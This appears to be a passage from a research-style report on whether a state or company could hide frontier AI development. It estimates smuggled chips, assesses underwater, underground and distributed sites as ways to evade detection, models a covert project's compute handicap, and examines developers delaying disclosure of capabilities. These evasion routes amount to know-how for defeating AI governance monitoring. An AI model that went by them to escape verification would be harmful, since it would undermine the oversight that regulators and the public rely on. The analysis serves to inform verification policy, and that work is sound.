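Counting chips also helps limit how large a hidden cluster could be. Epoch AI has not matched 4.5 million of 20.2 million chips to a company. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work could trace many of the unmatched chips, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for, and they use this as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. The ceiling is very loose, because a million chips in one place would need around a gigawatt of power, and outsiders have found sites of that size.

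Chips smuggled into China are the best-documented group of diverted chips, so they can be used to test this ceiling. If smugglers had moved several million, a ceiling of one million would be too low. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Newer chips count for more than one H100e each, so the estimate in actual chips is lower, at about 466,000, with a range of 211,000 to 1.1 million that is almost entirely below the ceiling.

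Epoch AI calculated its figure in two ways. One starts with evidence of chips leaving the legal supply chain, drawn from indictments and press investigations that together allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of this. US prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Most of the allegations remain unproven in court, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China.

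The researchers then had to guess what share of smuggling investigators detect. They assumed about a quarter, with a range from 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This produced a central estimate of 530,000 H100e.

The other calculation starts with the market inside China and multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. Both numbers are very uncertain. For 2024 the researchers allowed for 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. Assuming that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, they estimated 700,000 H100e.

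The two results are reassuringly close, but other published estimates confirm them less than they appear to. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024. ChinaTalk started from that figure to reach its total of 452,000 H100e through 2025, and Epoch AI borrowed much of the think tank's method for the market side. An error in the center's assumptions about sellers could therefore affect all three estimates.

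C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, worked from documents instead of models and found far fewer chips. Chinese government records showed universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Trade data from 2023 to 2025 showed 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on the way to Hong Kong and China. At the price the universities paid, roughly $30,000 a chip, the shipments would contain about 450 chips. Together, the purchases and shipments come to about a thousandth of Epoch AI's central estimate. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, because it counted only chips named explicitly in the records and the university records cover only six months. The findings confirm that the trade exists and continues,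 but they don't show whether the total is nearer 300,000 or 1.5 million chips.

The Megaspeed case also exposes a weakness in the ceiling, because tracing a chip to its owner does not establish where the chip is. If Bloomberg's figures are right, the buyer of 50,000 chips was known but their location was not. Some of the 15.7 million chips that Epoch AI has traced to companies could in principle be missing in the same way, although large American cloud companies would have little reason to lose track of theirs.

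Access to company records could lower the ceiling considerably. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post about a proposed agreement between the United States and China, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the two governments could together trace 98.5% of existing chips, using customer records from companies such as Nvidia. Of 20.2 million chips, that would leave about 300,000 untraced. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled chips alone is higher than that, so the two governments would need to trace many smuggled chips to their final buyers. This is plausible with China's help, because many of the sellers advertise.

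### Smuggled chips and secret projects

Smuggled chips are hidden from the American officials who enforce export controls, but they need not be hidden from anyone in China, where selling them is not illegal. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces, many of which had only dozens of chips. One vendor told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. Epoch AI lists a $120 million order for 2,400 chips, which a broker arranged for a maker of electrical appliances. The order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check that the equipment was properly installed.

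Buyers like these want chips for ordinary business or research, and their purchases are scattered. The smuggling estimates are evidence of how many chips a secret project in China could draw on, but not that such a project exists. On Epoch AI's central estimate, a site of 10,000 H100e would need 1.5% of the smuggled total, and a site of 100,000 would need 15%. A Chinese government project would not have to use smuggled chips. About two-thirds of the country's AI compute came from legal imports or domestic factories, and the state could direct some of that to a secret site without breaking its own laws.

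### Data centres under the sea

Some people worry that compute could be hidden underwater, where satellites can't photograph it and seawater can cool it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) analyzes a hypothetical underwater cluster of 100,000 H100e. It assumes the cluster would need 150 to 200 megawatts and consist of 75 to 100 sealed 2-megawatt pods, spread over 2 to 9 hectares of seabed and connected to land by cable.

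Nobody has built an undersea cluster close to this size. Microsoft's Project Natick kept a capsule of 864 servers on the seabed off the Orkney Islands from 2018 to 2020, and it drew 240 kilowatts. The Chinese company Highlander runs commercial pods off Hainan. The imagined cluster would draw more than 600 times as much power as Natick, but Teague and colleagues see no serious difficulty powering or cooling it, since undersea cables already carry gigawatts.

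Maintenance is the main obstacle. Natick's servers failed about one-eighth as often as similar servers on land, probably because the capsule held dry nitrogen and no people. When a server did fail, it stayed off until the capsule came up, and the others took over its work. A failure disrupts a large training run more because the chips constantly exchange results. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 H100s would be interrupted roughly every half hour. Many repairs are simple but have to be done by hand, such as unplugging a network part and plugging it back in, or cleaning dust off an optical fibre. A rich state could install a lot of spare equipment instead, but this would be expensive and involve long delays.

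Outsiders would have a better chance of noticing the cluster during construction than afterwards. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and the pods need similar pressure-proof hulls, so the work would probably happen at a few large shipyards that satellites can watch. About 60 ships worldwide lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle heavy power cables. Like other commercial ships, they broadcast their positions. Once the cluster was running, its heat would probably be indistinguishable from natural variation in sea temperature, except in shallow, calm water. Microphones would need to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres, usually inside the host's territorial waters, and would pick up a hum much like that of a wind farm or a pumping station. But repair ships would keep returning and might draw attention.

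Teague and colleagues conclude that an underwater site is possible but much less likely than one underground or in an ordinary-looking industrial building. Sites on land would be easier to maintain and would attract less attention during construction, though they might be easier to find once built. These are judgements about relative difficulty, and Teague and colleagues did not study sites on land in as much detail as underwater ones.

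### A military site near Beijing

A computing site could be built underground, and satellite images can show a large excavation clearly without establishing what it is for. In January 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China was building a military complex about 30 kilometres south-west of Beijing. The site covers about six square kilometres and would be ten times the size of the Pentagon, according to Global Construction Review's *China building ‘doomsday fortress’ 10 times bigger than Pentagon*. Military experts who looked at the satellite images suspected that the excavations were for bunkers to protect officials in a nuclear war. According to Asia Times, the newspaper dated the start of construction to mid-2024 and counted at least 100 cranes, but guards or officials stopped its reporters from getting close.

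The work has continued where satellites can photograph it. Al Jazeera's Arabic-language report *A Military City Near Beijing* (2026) compares a January 2023 image showing villages and farmland with a May 2026 image showing very large concrete buildings. Between January and April 2026, builders put roofs on several of the central blocks, and the number of cranes fell.

The idea that the complex might hide an AI project is speculation. Joe Webster, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, presents it as a personal opinion in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*. He argues that the site has room for a huge data centre, that part of it is underground, and that a command centre would explain the heavy security. He says there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, and describes his search for signs of it as preliminary and non-specialist.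 He also thinks the complex probably is a hardened command centre, whatever else it may be.

The satellite images do little to favour Webster's theory, because a command bunker and a hidden data centre would both require deep excavation, a great deal of concrete and tight security. The size of the plot is weak evidence too, because many places have room for a large data centre. Khazna's 100-megawatt site at Ajman takes up a tenth of a square kilometre. Signs of far more power and cooling than a headquarters needs would be stronger evidence, because chips give off as much heat in a bunker as anywhere else. Nobody has publicly reported such signs.

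### Spreading the work across many sites

A project can make a search for large sites less effective by spreading its chips across many small ones. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) defines distributed training as the use of several physically distant groups of chips to train one model under central coordination. Each site's cooling, power and staff depend on the number of chips there, while the model's training depends on the total across all sites. A hundred data centres of 1,000 H100e each have as much computing power as one of 100,000, and each of the smaller ones might look like part of a hospital.

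Large companies have a different reason to split their training, because they may struggle to get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres. Epoch AI expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts before they resort to this. The dozen sites would average more than 800 megawatts each, so splitting the run would not hide them.

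Training across thousands of small sites over the ordinary internet would matter more for secrecy, but so far it has worked only on a much smaller scale. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest such runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of leading models, and that the biggest active network trained at about one three-hundredth of the speed of a leading data centre. The compute used by these projects was growing about twentyfold a year, against fivefold for leading models. At those rates they would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubted that they could keep growing fast enough to do so this decade.

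One reason they lag is that training becomes less efficient as the number of sites increases. In the experiments Epoch AI cites, going from one site to eight had the same effect on the model as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase cost as much again, the penalty would build up as follows:

100 sites: 1.5 multiplied by itself about 2.2 times ≈ 2.5 times the compute

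10,000 sites: 1.5 multiplied by itself about 4.4 times ≈ 6 times the compute

Epoch AI extrapolated the figure for 10,000 sites from experiments far smaller than a frontier training run, and it calls the extrapolation naive. Better methods could reduce the penalty.

Epoch AI also doubts that these networks will grow much because leading companies can afford efficient data centres, which leaves internet training to smaller firms and volunteers. Its forecast does not cover a government that cares more about secrecy than efficiency and might accept the inefficiency. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that splitting a run over many small sites makes searches for large sites less effective, but that chip registries, whistleblowers and inspections could restore much of the monitoring.

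Arithmetic partly supports that conclusion. Spreading the chips makes each site harder to find but gives searchers more sites to find. If each of 100 sites had an independent 2% chance of discovery, searchers would have about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one. However, they might not learn much from one small data centre, because nothing about the building would show that it was part of something larger.

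The need for extra chips is harder to dismiss. At the penalty calculated above, a project spread over 100 sites would need about 250,000 H100e to match 100,000 at one site. For a project that relied on smuggled chips, that would be nearly two-fifths of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

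## How far could a hidden project get with the compute it could hide?

A fleet of 500,000 H100e would have less than a third of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If chip production keeps growing at its recent pace, that would be about one four-hundredth of the world's AI compute by 2029. A covert project with this fleet might eventually supply enough compute for transformative AI if the amount needed is fixed, but it would start far behind if it had to keep pace with open rivals.

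### The *AI 2040* model

The most detailed public model of a covert project comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence (AI that is smarter than people in every way). They track down nearly all AI chips, move them to data centres that both sides can inspect, and raise the permitted level of capability together. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The AI Futures Project recommends the agreement rather than forecasting it, but it does predict the agreement's effects, including what would happen if China cheated.

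China would start cheating about a year before the agreement by diverting chips. The group estimates that a competent Chinese effort could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, assuming the United States also carries out its side of the policy competently. Astral Codex Ten uses a hidden share of 1.5%, just above the top of that interval. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, say that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that countries could declare to one another. These figures all appear to come from the same forecasters, so their agreement adds little independent support.

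The scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029, so the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million. The top of that range matches ChinaTalk's estimate of China's current total. The 200 million seems a reasonable extrapolation. If the 15 million H100e of late 2025 grew 2.25-fold a year, the rate in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, the total would reach about 170 million after three years. At the more recent rate of 2.6-fold, it would reach about 260 million.

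The group's median estimate is that China could divert 1.5 million H100e, before accounting for detection. In the branch of the scenario that follows a covert Chinese project, the project has only about 500,000. The lower figure would make sense if searchers found some of the diverted chips, or if the project stayed small to avoid being found.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a covert project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. The group's scenario also gives the project less than a 10% chance of both staying undetected and moving fast enough, so the group concludes that the strategy would not be worth trying. A reader commenting on its blog objected that slowing America down could be a goal in itself. China would gain that slowdown whether or not its secret project succeeded. This is a good objection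 to the conclusion that China would not try, but it doesn't change how far the project would get.

In *Plan A*, a follow-up post on what the group still needs to research, Larsen (2026) calls the modelling of covert projects a best guess. Team members had different intuitions about it, and Larsen expects more work could improve it a good deal.

### The compute handicap

A simple calculation shows why the group thinks the project would be slow. In the scenario about half of the world's compute goes to AI research and development:

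500,000 ÷ 200,000,000 = 0.25% of all AI compute

500,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.5% of the compute used for AI research

The covert project therefore has a 200-fold handicap. Its chips can't multiply, but algorithmic progress lets it do more with the ones it has. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year. The time the project needs to make up the handicap is then:

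years = log(handicap) ÷ log(yearly improvement) = log(200) ÷ log(3) ≈ 4.8

After 4.8 years, 500,000 H100e would achieve what 100 million could at the start. The table repeats the calculation for the group's median, for both ends of its interval, and for a slower rate of progress.

| Hidden compute (H100e) | Share of world compute | Handicap | Years at threefold a year | Years at 1.5-fold a year |
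|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,800,000 | 1.4% | 36-fold | 3.3 | 8.8 |
| 1,500,000 | 0.75% | 67-fold | 3.8 | 10.4 |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 200-fold | 4.8 | 13.1 |
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 500-fold | 5.7 | 15.3 |

Hiding fourteen times as many chips saves the project 2.4 years at the faster rate, while slower algorithmic progress delays it by five to ten years. An inspector who finds half of the hidden chips delays the project by less than eight months at the faster rate, because halving the fleet only doubles its disadvantage in computing power. Keeping new methods from the project could delay it much more.

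### How fast do methods improve?

The whole calculation depends on the assumed rate of threefold a year, and prices are a poor way to measure the real rate. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the price of running a model, per unit of text, falls about 98% a year, or roughly fortyfold. At that rate a 200-fold handicap would disappear in under a year and a half. But the price of running a model of a given quality also falls when companies train smaller models on the outputs of bigger ones, accept lower profits or buy better chips, so the drop doesn't show that a developer can train a new frontier model with a fortieth of the compute.

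A comparison between countries gives a rough check. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which found that a 16-fold American advantage in training compute would imply a lead of about 13 months. If so, a year of progress at the frontier is equivalent to about a 13-fold increase in training compute. Part of that progress comes from growth in compute itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the compute used to train the most notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, and Epoch AI puts recent growth for leading models nearer fivefold. Dividing 13 by these rates leaves roughly a 2.6- to 3.2-fold gain a year from better methods.

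That is close to the assumption, but it's an inference from a second-hand figure, and it treats a lead as depending only on compute and methods. By the same reasoning, a covert project with a 200-fold handicap would start a little over two years behind the frontier. The project would need almost five years to reach the level the frontier was at on that starting day, because it could improve only its methods, while the frontier had also been increasing its compute.

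### What the calculation leaves out

If leading developers kept increasing their training compute 4.1-fold a year, after 4.8 years they would be using about 900 times as much as at the start. They would also have all the new methods. In an open race, a covert project with a fixed fleet would therefore fall further behind every year and could only reach transformative AI after others had it. An agreement changes this by holding the frontier back. In *AI 2040*, the two governments let permitted AI reach the level of the best human experts by the mid-2030s and then pause, which gives a covert project a fixed target.

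The 200-fold figure also compares the project with every other developer put together. That suits *AI 2040*, where all AI research is public and each company can build on the others' work. In a race between secretive companies, the project should instead be compared with the leading one. If that company had a fifth of the world's research compute, the covert project's handicap would be 40-fold and it would need about 3.4 years, not 4.8. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), makes a similar point about countries. It estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips to China's 4.6 million by the end of 2025, but argued that these totals matter less than whether China could concentrate enough compute in one laboratory.

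Research also needs compute, to run the experiments that show which ideas work. The calculation gives the covert project a threefold improvement every year without counting the compute needed to achieve it. A project that had to discover its own methods would run its experiments on the same small fleet it used for training. One reader of *AI 2040* was baffled that the leading companies are about a year from superintelligence when the agreement takes hold, while the timing of the covert branch implies that the hidden project gets there in about 2044. The group replied that compute drives progress. If the speed of research rose in proportion to compute, the project would need 200 years to repeat one year of the frontier's work. If compute made no difference, it would need one year. If speed rose with the square root of compute, it would need about 14 years (√200 ≈ 14), which matches the scenario's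 date. The square root is only an illustration, but any forecast of more than a decade depends on an assumption somewhere between the two extremes.

The project may not have to discover its own methods. The agreement in *AI 2040* makes all AI research public, so a covert project could read every result. The scenario's governments therefore try to get most of their progress from larger training runs, which the project can't copy, and relatively little from new methods. Some methods would be hard to copy even when published. A project could copy a model's design fairly easily, but it would struggle to reproduce a huge library of practice tasks or to benefit from a technique that only helps on a very large fleet of chips.

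A covert project could also use distillation, training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. This takes far less compute than discovering the same abilities independently. Heffernan reports the Institute for Progress's estimate that distillation closes about half of the 13-month gap between American and Chinese developers. The project could open ordinary accounts with public chatbots, although the chatbots' developers may notice unusually heavy use. It could not use distillation to overtake the models it was copying.

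Spreading 500,000 H100e over many sites would also make training less efficient. Chips break too, and the project's fleet would shrink if it avoided buying replacements to stay hidden.

### How large a model could it train?

The handicap describes the project's position relative to others, but the fleet is large in absolute terms. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that an openly funded American national project could assemble about 27 million H100e and perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. Scaling that down:

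3 × 10²⁹ × (500,000 ÷ 27,000,000) ≈ 5.6 × 10²⁷ operations

If the chips were spread over 100 sites, the penalty for distributed training would reduce this to roughly 2 × 10²⁷ operations. The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have used more than 10²⁶ operations was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. If the trend at that time had continued, about 30 models would have passed that mark by the start of 2027. In a little over three months, the covert project could therefore train a model with 20 to 50 times the 10²⁶ operations that marked the frontier in early 2025.

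Nobody knows whether 10²⁷ or 10²⁸ operations would be enough to develop transformative AI. If they were, the hidden project's handicap would affect only whether it got there first. The compute required also falls over time. If methods improved threefold a year and the price of computing kept falling at the 30% a year Astral Codex Ten reports, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $700,000 in five years. Astral Codex Ten argues that this limits how long any agreement could last, because a few scattered university-sized computers may eventually be able to train a dangerous model, and nobody could rule out that someone had hidden them.

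### A breakthrough that needs little compute

Everything so far assumes that methods improve at a fairly steady rate, but Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects a more abrupt change. In *Foom and Doom* (2025) he argues that superintelligence will come from a kind of algorithm nobody has found yet, not from larger versions of today's language models. He thinks progress towards it is limited by how quickly researchers test ideas on toy models and publish the results online. Once someone has found and developed the new method, he expects tens of thousands of groups around the world to have enough compute to train a superintelligence from scratch.

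If he is right, we can learn little about who is close to transformative AI from maps of data centres and counts of chips. The decisive work would happen on machines that nobody tracks, so a government could shut every large data centre in the world without stopping it.

The human brain is the main reason to think a hidden project could get far. It runs on about 20 watts and learns a trade, a language and a good deal of physics from one person's experience. Estimates of how much computing it does differ by several orders of magnitude, but a common rough guess is 10¹⁵ operations a second, about half the peak rate of one H100. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds, so on that guess a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations by age 30. A thousand H100s, few enough to be hard to find, could perform that many in under six days. Training Grok 3 took more than a hundred times as many operations,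 and the model could not do most people's jobs.

This shows that a system could in principle learn very efficiently, but not that people will soon find out how to build one. Evolution also shaped the newborn brain over hundreds of millions of years, and an engineer might need compute to do the equivalent of that search. Supporters of the small-compute view can argue that whatever evolution passed on must be fairly compact, since the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of data. But the genome's size is weak evidence of how much search it took to find it.

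The record of the past fifteen years suggests that large fleets have an advantage. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* credits that growth with advanced chatbots, image generation and protein structure prediction. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Anyone could use it, but the most capable models have come mostly from organisations that could afford to train at enormous scale. The same might well happen with a new method. Even if it worked on a thousand chips, it would probably work better on a million, and the organisations with millions of chips read the same papers. *AI 2040* seems to agree, since it gives little weight to the chance that a small laboratory will find a new approach that makes large fleets unnecessary.

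That record is weaker evidence against Byrnes than it looks. It shows what happens when developers apply more compute to neural networks of roughly the current kind, which he can accept, but it can't show much about a method nobody has tried. The industry also puts most of its money into scaling, so most of the results would come from scaling even if he were right. Still, people have been looking for decades for ways to learn with far less compute, and their failure to find one should count as some evidence against him.

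A model trained with little compute, and without distillation, that matched the most compute-intensive models across a broad range of tasks would be strong evidence for Byrnes's view. So would a sudden hundredfold drop in the compute needed for some capability, since that figure usually declines steadily. Evidence against his view would include promising small experiments that stopped working at scale, or methods whose benefits appeared only in very large training runs. In that case, a small secret laboratory could not tell that it had the right idea.

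Some organisations already pursue alternatives openly. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence has had state backing since 2020 and has chosen not to build very large language models. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes another Chinese effort that trains AI agents through interaction with the physical world. If either succeeded, outsiders who judge progress by counting chips would be using the wrong measure.

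### DeepSeek

In January 2025, many people thought they were watching such a breakthrough. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, released R1, a model that nearly matched the best American ones on some measures. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Investors were alarmed by a figure of $5.6 million, which many of them took to be the full cost of building the model.

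DeepSeek had published that number a month earlier as the estimated rental cost of only the final training run for V3, the model from which it made R1. The run used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips, for about eight weeks. DeepSeek stated that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. It had also previewed its reasoning model in November 2024 and released V3 itself. CSET notes that DeepSeek's earlier work had attracted no attention outside China. The company had not kept its progress secret, and the people who were shocked were mostly those who had not been following it.

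The case supports part of the small-compute argument. Based on Nvidia's server specifications, 2,048 H800s would need about 3 megawatts of IT power, so a covert project could probably have hidden the final training run. But DeepSeek still saw access to chips as a constraint. IFP's *The H20 Problem* quotes its chief executive as saying that money had never been the company's problem, but bans on shipments of advanced chips were.

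Outsiders still disagree about what the rest of DeepSeek's fleet contained. A senior US State Department official told Reuters that the company had tried to use shell companies to get around export controls and had obtained H100s, which Nvidia could not legally sell to China. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek reportedly using shell companies to try and evade* reports Nvidia's reply that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. DeepSeek published its methods, its model and the size of its main training run, yet outsiders could not establish how many chips it had or what kind they were.

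A new technique has since reduced some of that uncertainty. In November 2026 Unemployment Labs, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, looked for traces of hardware in the weights of published Chinese models. Before training begins, a program fills a model with random numbers. Their pattern depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has, and faint traces of it survive training. According to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*, the researchers searched for the chip and settings that would reproduce the traces, then confirmed some matches on physical chips. They also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time.

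DeepSeek's V3 matched the Hopper generation of chips, which includes the H100 and the H800. The method can't tell those two apart, so it doesn't settle the argument between Nvidia and the State Department. DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, and recent models from three other Chinese companies matched the newer Blackwell generation, which Nvidia may not export to China. Barik's *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI* reports an estimate that five training runs together needed about 12,000 Blackwell chips (range 7,000 to 22,000). The fingerprint comes from the chips that generated a model's initial weights, which may not be the chips that trained it, and it doesn't show which country the chips were in.

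A Blackwell chip has more than twice the computing power of an H100, so 12,000 of them come to around 30,000 H100e. The hidden fleet in *AI 2040* would have more than fifteen times as much. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese developers' models trail the American frontier by about six and a half months, and a covert project of that size could easily match their final training runs. But those developers also benefited from published research, distillation and the much larger amount of compute they spent on experiments, which the chip estimate doesn't include. The researchers could examine these models only because the companies had released the weights, so they couldn't test a model that a covert project kept to itself.

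## Can a developer hide what its models can do when its data centres are in plain sight?

A company whose data centres already appear on public maps does not have to smuggle chips or train over slow connections. It can use its whole fleet and only has to hide what the fleet has produced.

One piece of work at OpenAI suggests how little of this is visible from outside. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how an unreleased model proved that it can. Many copies of the model, running as agents that work on a task by themselves, found the proof after about 88 hours. Across all the problems OpenAI tried in that effort, the agents wrote about 300 billion tokens, the short chunks of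 text that language models produce.

300 billion tokens ÷ 316,800 seconds ≈ 950,000 tokens per second

If we guess that each H100e generated only 20 tokens a second, the work would have occupied about 47,000 H100e, or less than 3% of the fleet OpenAI had at the end of 2025. This estimate leaves out the computing needed to process the text the agents read. But even several times as much computing would have been hidden by the normal variation in a data centre's power use.

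### The release lag

Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, describe developers spending weeks or months testing a model for safety, evaluating it and adjusting it internally before a possible release. A developer with something to hide could claim that a longer delay was for testing.

Some writers use "internal deployment" only for models that nobody outside the company can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) calls those "unreleased models" instead, and argues that a company's own use of a model matters whether or not customers can buy it too. This is relevant to secrecy because people can have access to a model without knowing what its developer can do with it. For example, the group of agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem had about 10,000 members working at once, and few customers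 could afford that many copies of any model.

The release lag ends when the public learns of a capability, which may be well before anyone outside can test the model. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who published the estimate of three to nine months in 2025, called it a guess and listed no cases. His post had been in his drafts for a year, so the estimate may describe 2024 better than 2025. He expected that, by default, the existence of AGI would be a closely guarded secret for some months, and that its developers would try to prolong the secret while using the system to build stronger ones. If AI speeds up research, a lag of the same number of months will hide a larger advance.

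### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it, according to Maheshwari and colleagues. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software, because it was unusually good at hacking. In June the company launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. For about two months, the public knew the model existed but had to rely on Anthropic and its partners for information about what it could do.

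More of the model's abilities became public later. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, reports that researchers used Mythos Preview to find two new cryptographic attacks. One greatly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other works on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use, and Anthropic published the details. Anthropic had announced the model more than three months earlier, so outsiders can know that a model exists without knowing important things it can do.

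### The model behind the 722 manuscripts

OpenAI says it had been training the model that solved Navier–Stokes since 28 August 2026. On 1 September the company said it would soon release GPT-6 Astra broadly but would at first limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Customers would reasonably have assumed Astra was OpenAI's best model. The agents found the proof on 5 September. OpenAI published it on 8 September and disclosed that the model behind it was "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra".

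The public thus learned of the model 11 days after the stated start of its training. That seems too short to build a frontier model from scratch, since pre-training alone takes weeks or months. The date may mark the start of further training on a model OpenAI already had, in which case some of the capability could be older.

Later in September OpenAI announced that the model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems, but did not say which ones, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts, along with versions of many proofs in Lean (a language in which a computer checks every step), ten summaries of the model's reasoning and estimates of the compute used, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The company did not publish its prompts or the model's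 name, and it was still "working to responsibly release" the model. A panel of mathematicians that advised OpenAI had urged AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the compute, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

Announcing a result without the supporting material can also make a model look better than it is. On 26 October OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved part of another famous problem, concerning the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics. Five outside physicists checked the result and said on 10 November that they were satisfied, but they had by then published only the Lean version, about a million lines of code. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that nobody had yet shared the 1,147-page written proof. The physicists released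 it after about a month of secrecy and much criticism.

*The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a hostile blog post on the episode, accepts that the documents included a check of the Lean version, but calls OpenAI's description of a related result fraudulent. The company had written of a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the main theory of particle physics, although the construction has no Higgs field, an essential part of that theory. The blogger's complaint about secrecy is persuasive even if "fraudulent" is too strong, because for a month specialists could read OpenAI's description of the work but could not check whether it was fair.

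### Weaknesses in encryption

On 2 December 2026 three US agencies disclosed that American AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography in current use. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic 2026) that their researchers had found the weaknesses separately "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US encryption standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

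The companies have not named an algorithm or disclosed their methods. They have also withheld the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders can't work out the release lag, though the wording suggests it is at least weeks. The public doesn't know which models made the discoveries or how much better those models are than the ones on sale.

The order in which people found out matches Kokotajlo's prediction that a company would tell the White House long before it told the public. But this only weakly supports his view of AGI, because security researchers normally report a serious flaw in private so that others can fix it before attackers learn of it. In July Anthropic had published its attacks on HAWK and AES in detail because no one depended on the schemes it had broken. It probably withheld the December findings more because the information was dangerous than because it was becoming more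 secretive in general.

### Results that nobody announced

Some results stay inside a company unannounced. On 4 December OpenAI published a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem about the shapes of four-dimensional spaces. *Nature* learned that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had obtained similar results but decided not to publish them, according to 72news.ru's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (2026). Without OpenAI's paper, outsiders might not have heard about Alpöge's work for a long time.

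OpenAI may also have published an important result without noticing it. The computer scientists Or Zamir and Ryan Williams found a step in the company's long paper of 24 November on multiplying matrices that, by their analysis, settles whether checking a list for duplicates takes a circuit that grows faster than the list, a question open since the early 1970s. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that Zamir considers it unclear whether anyone at OpenAI had seen the step's significance.

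| Case | What stayed hidden | From whom | For how long | What the developer announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The model and its hacking ability | The public | At least six weeks | The model, with access for selected organisations |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | The model, then most of its results | The public | 11 days from the stated start of training; up to four more weeks for the results | The proofs and estimates of compute, but not the prompts or the model's name |
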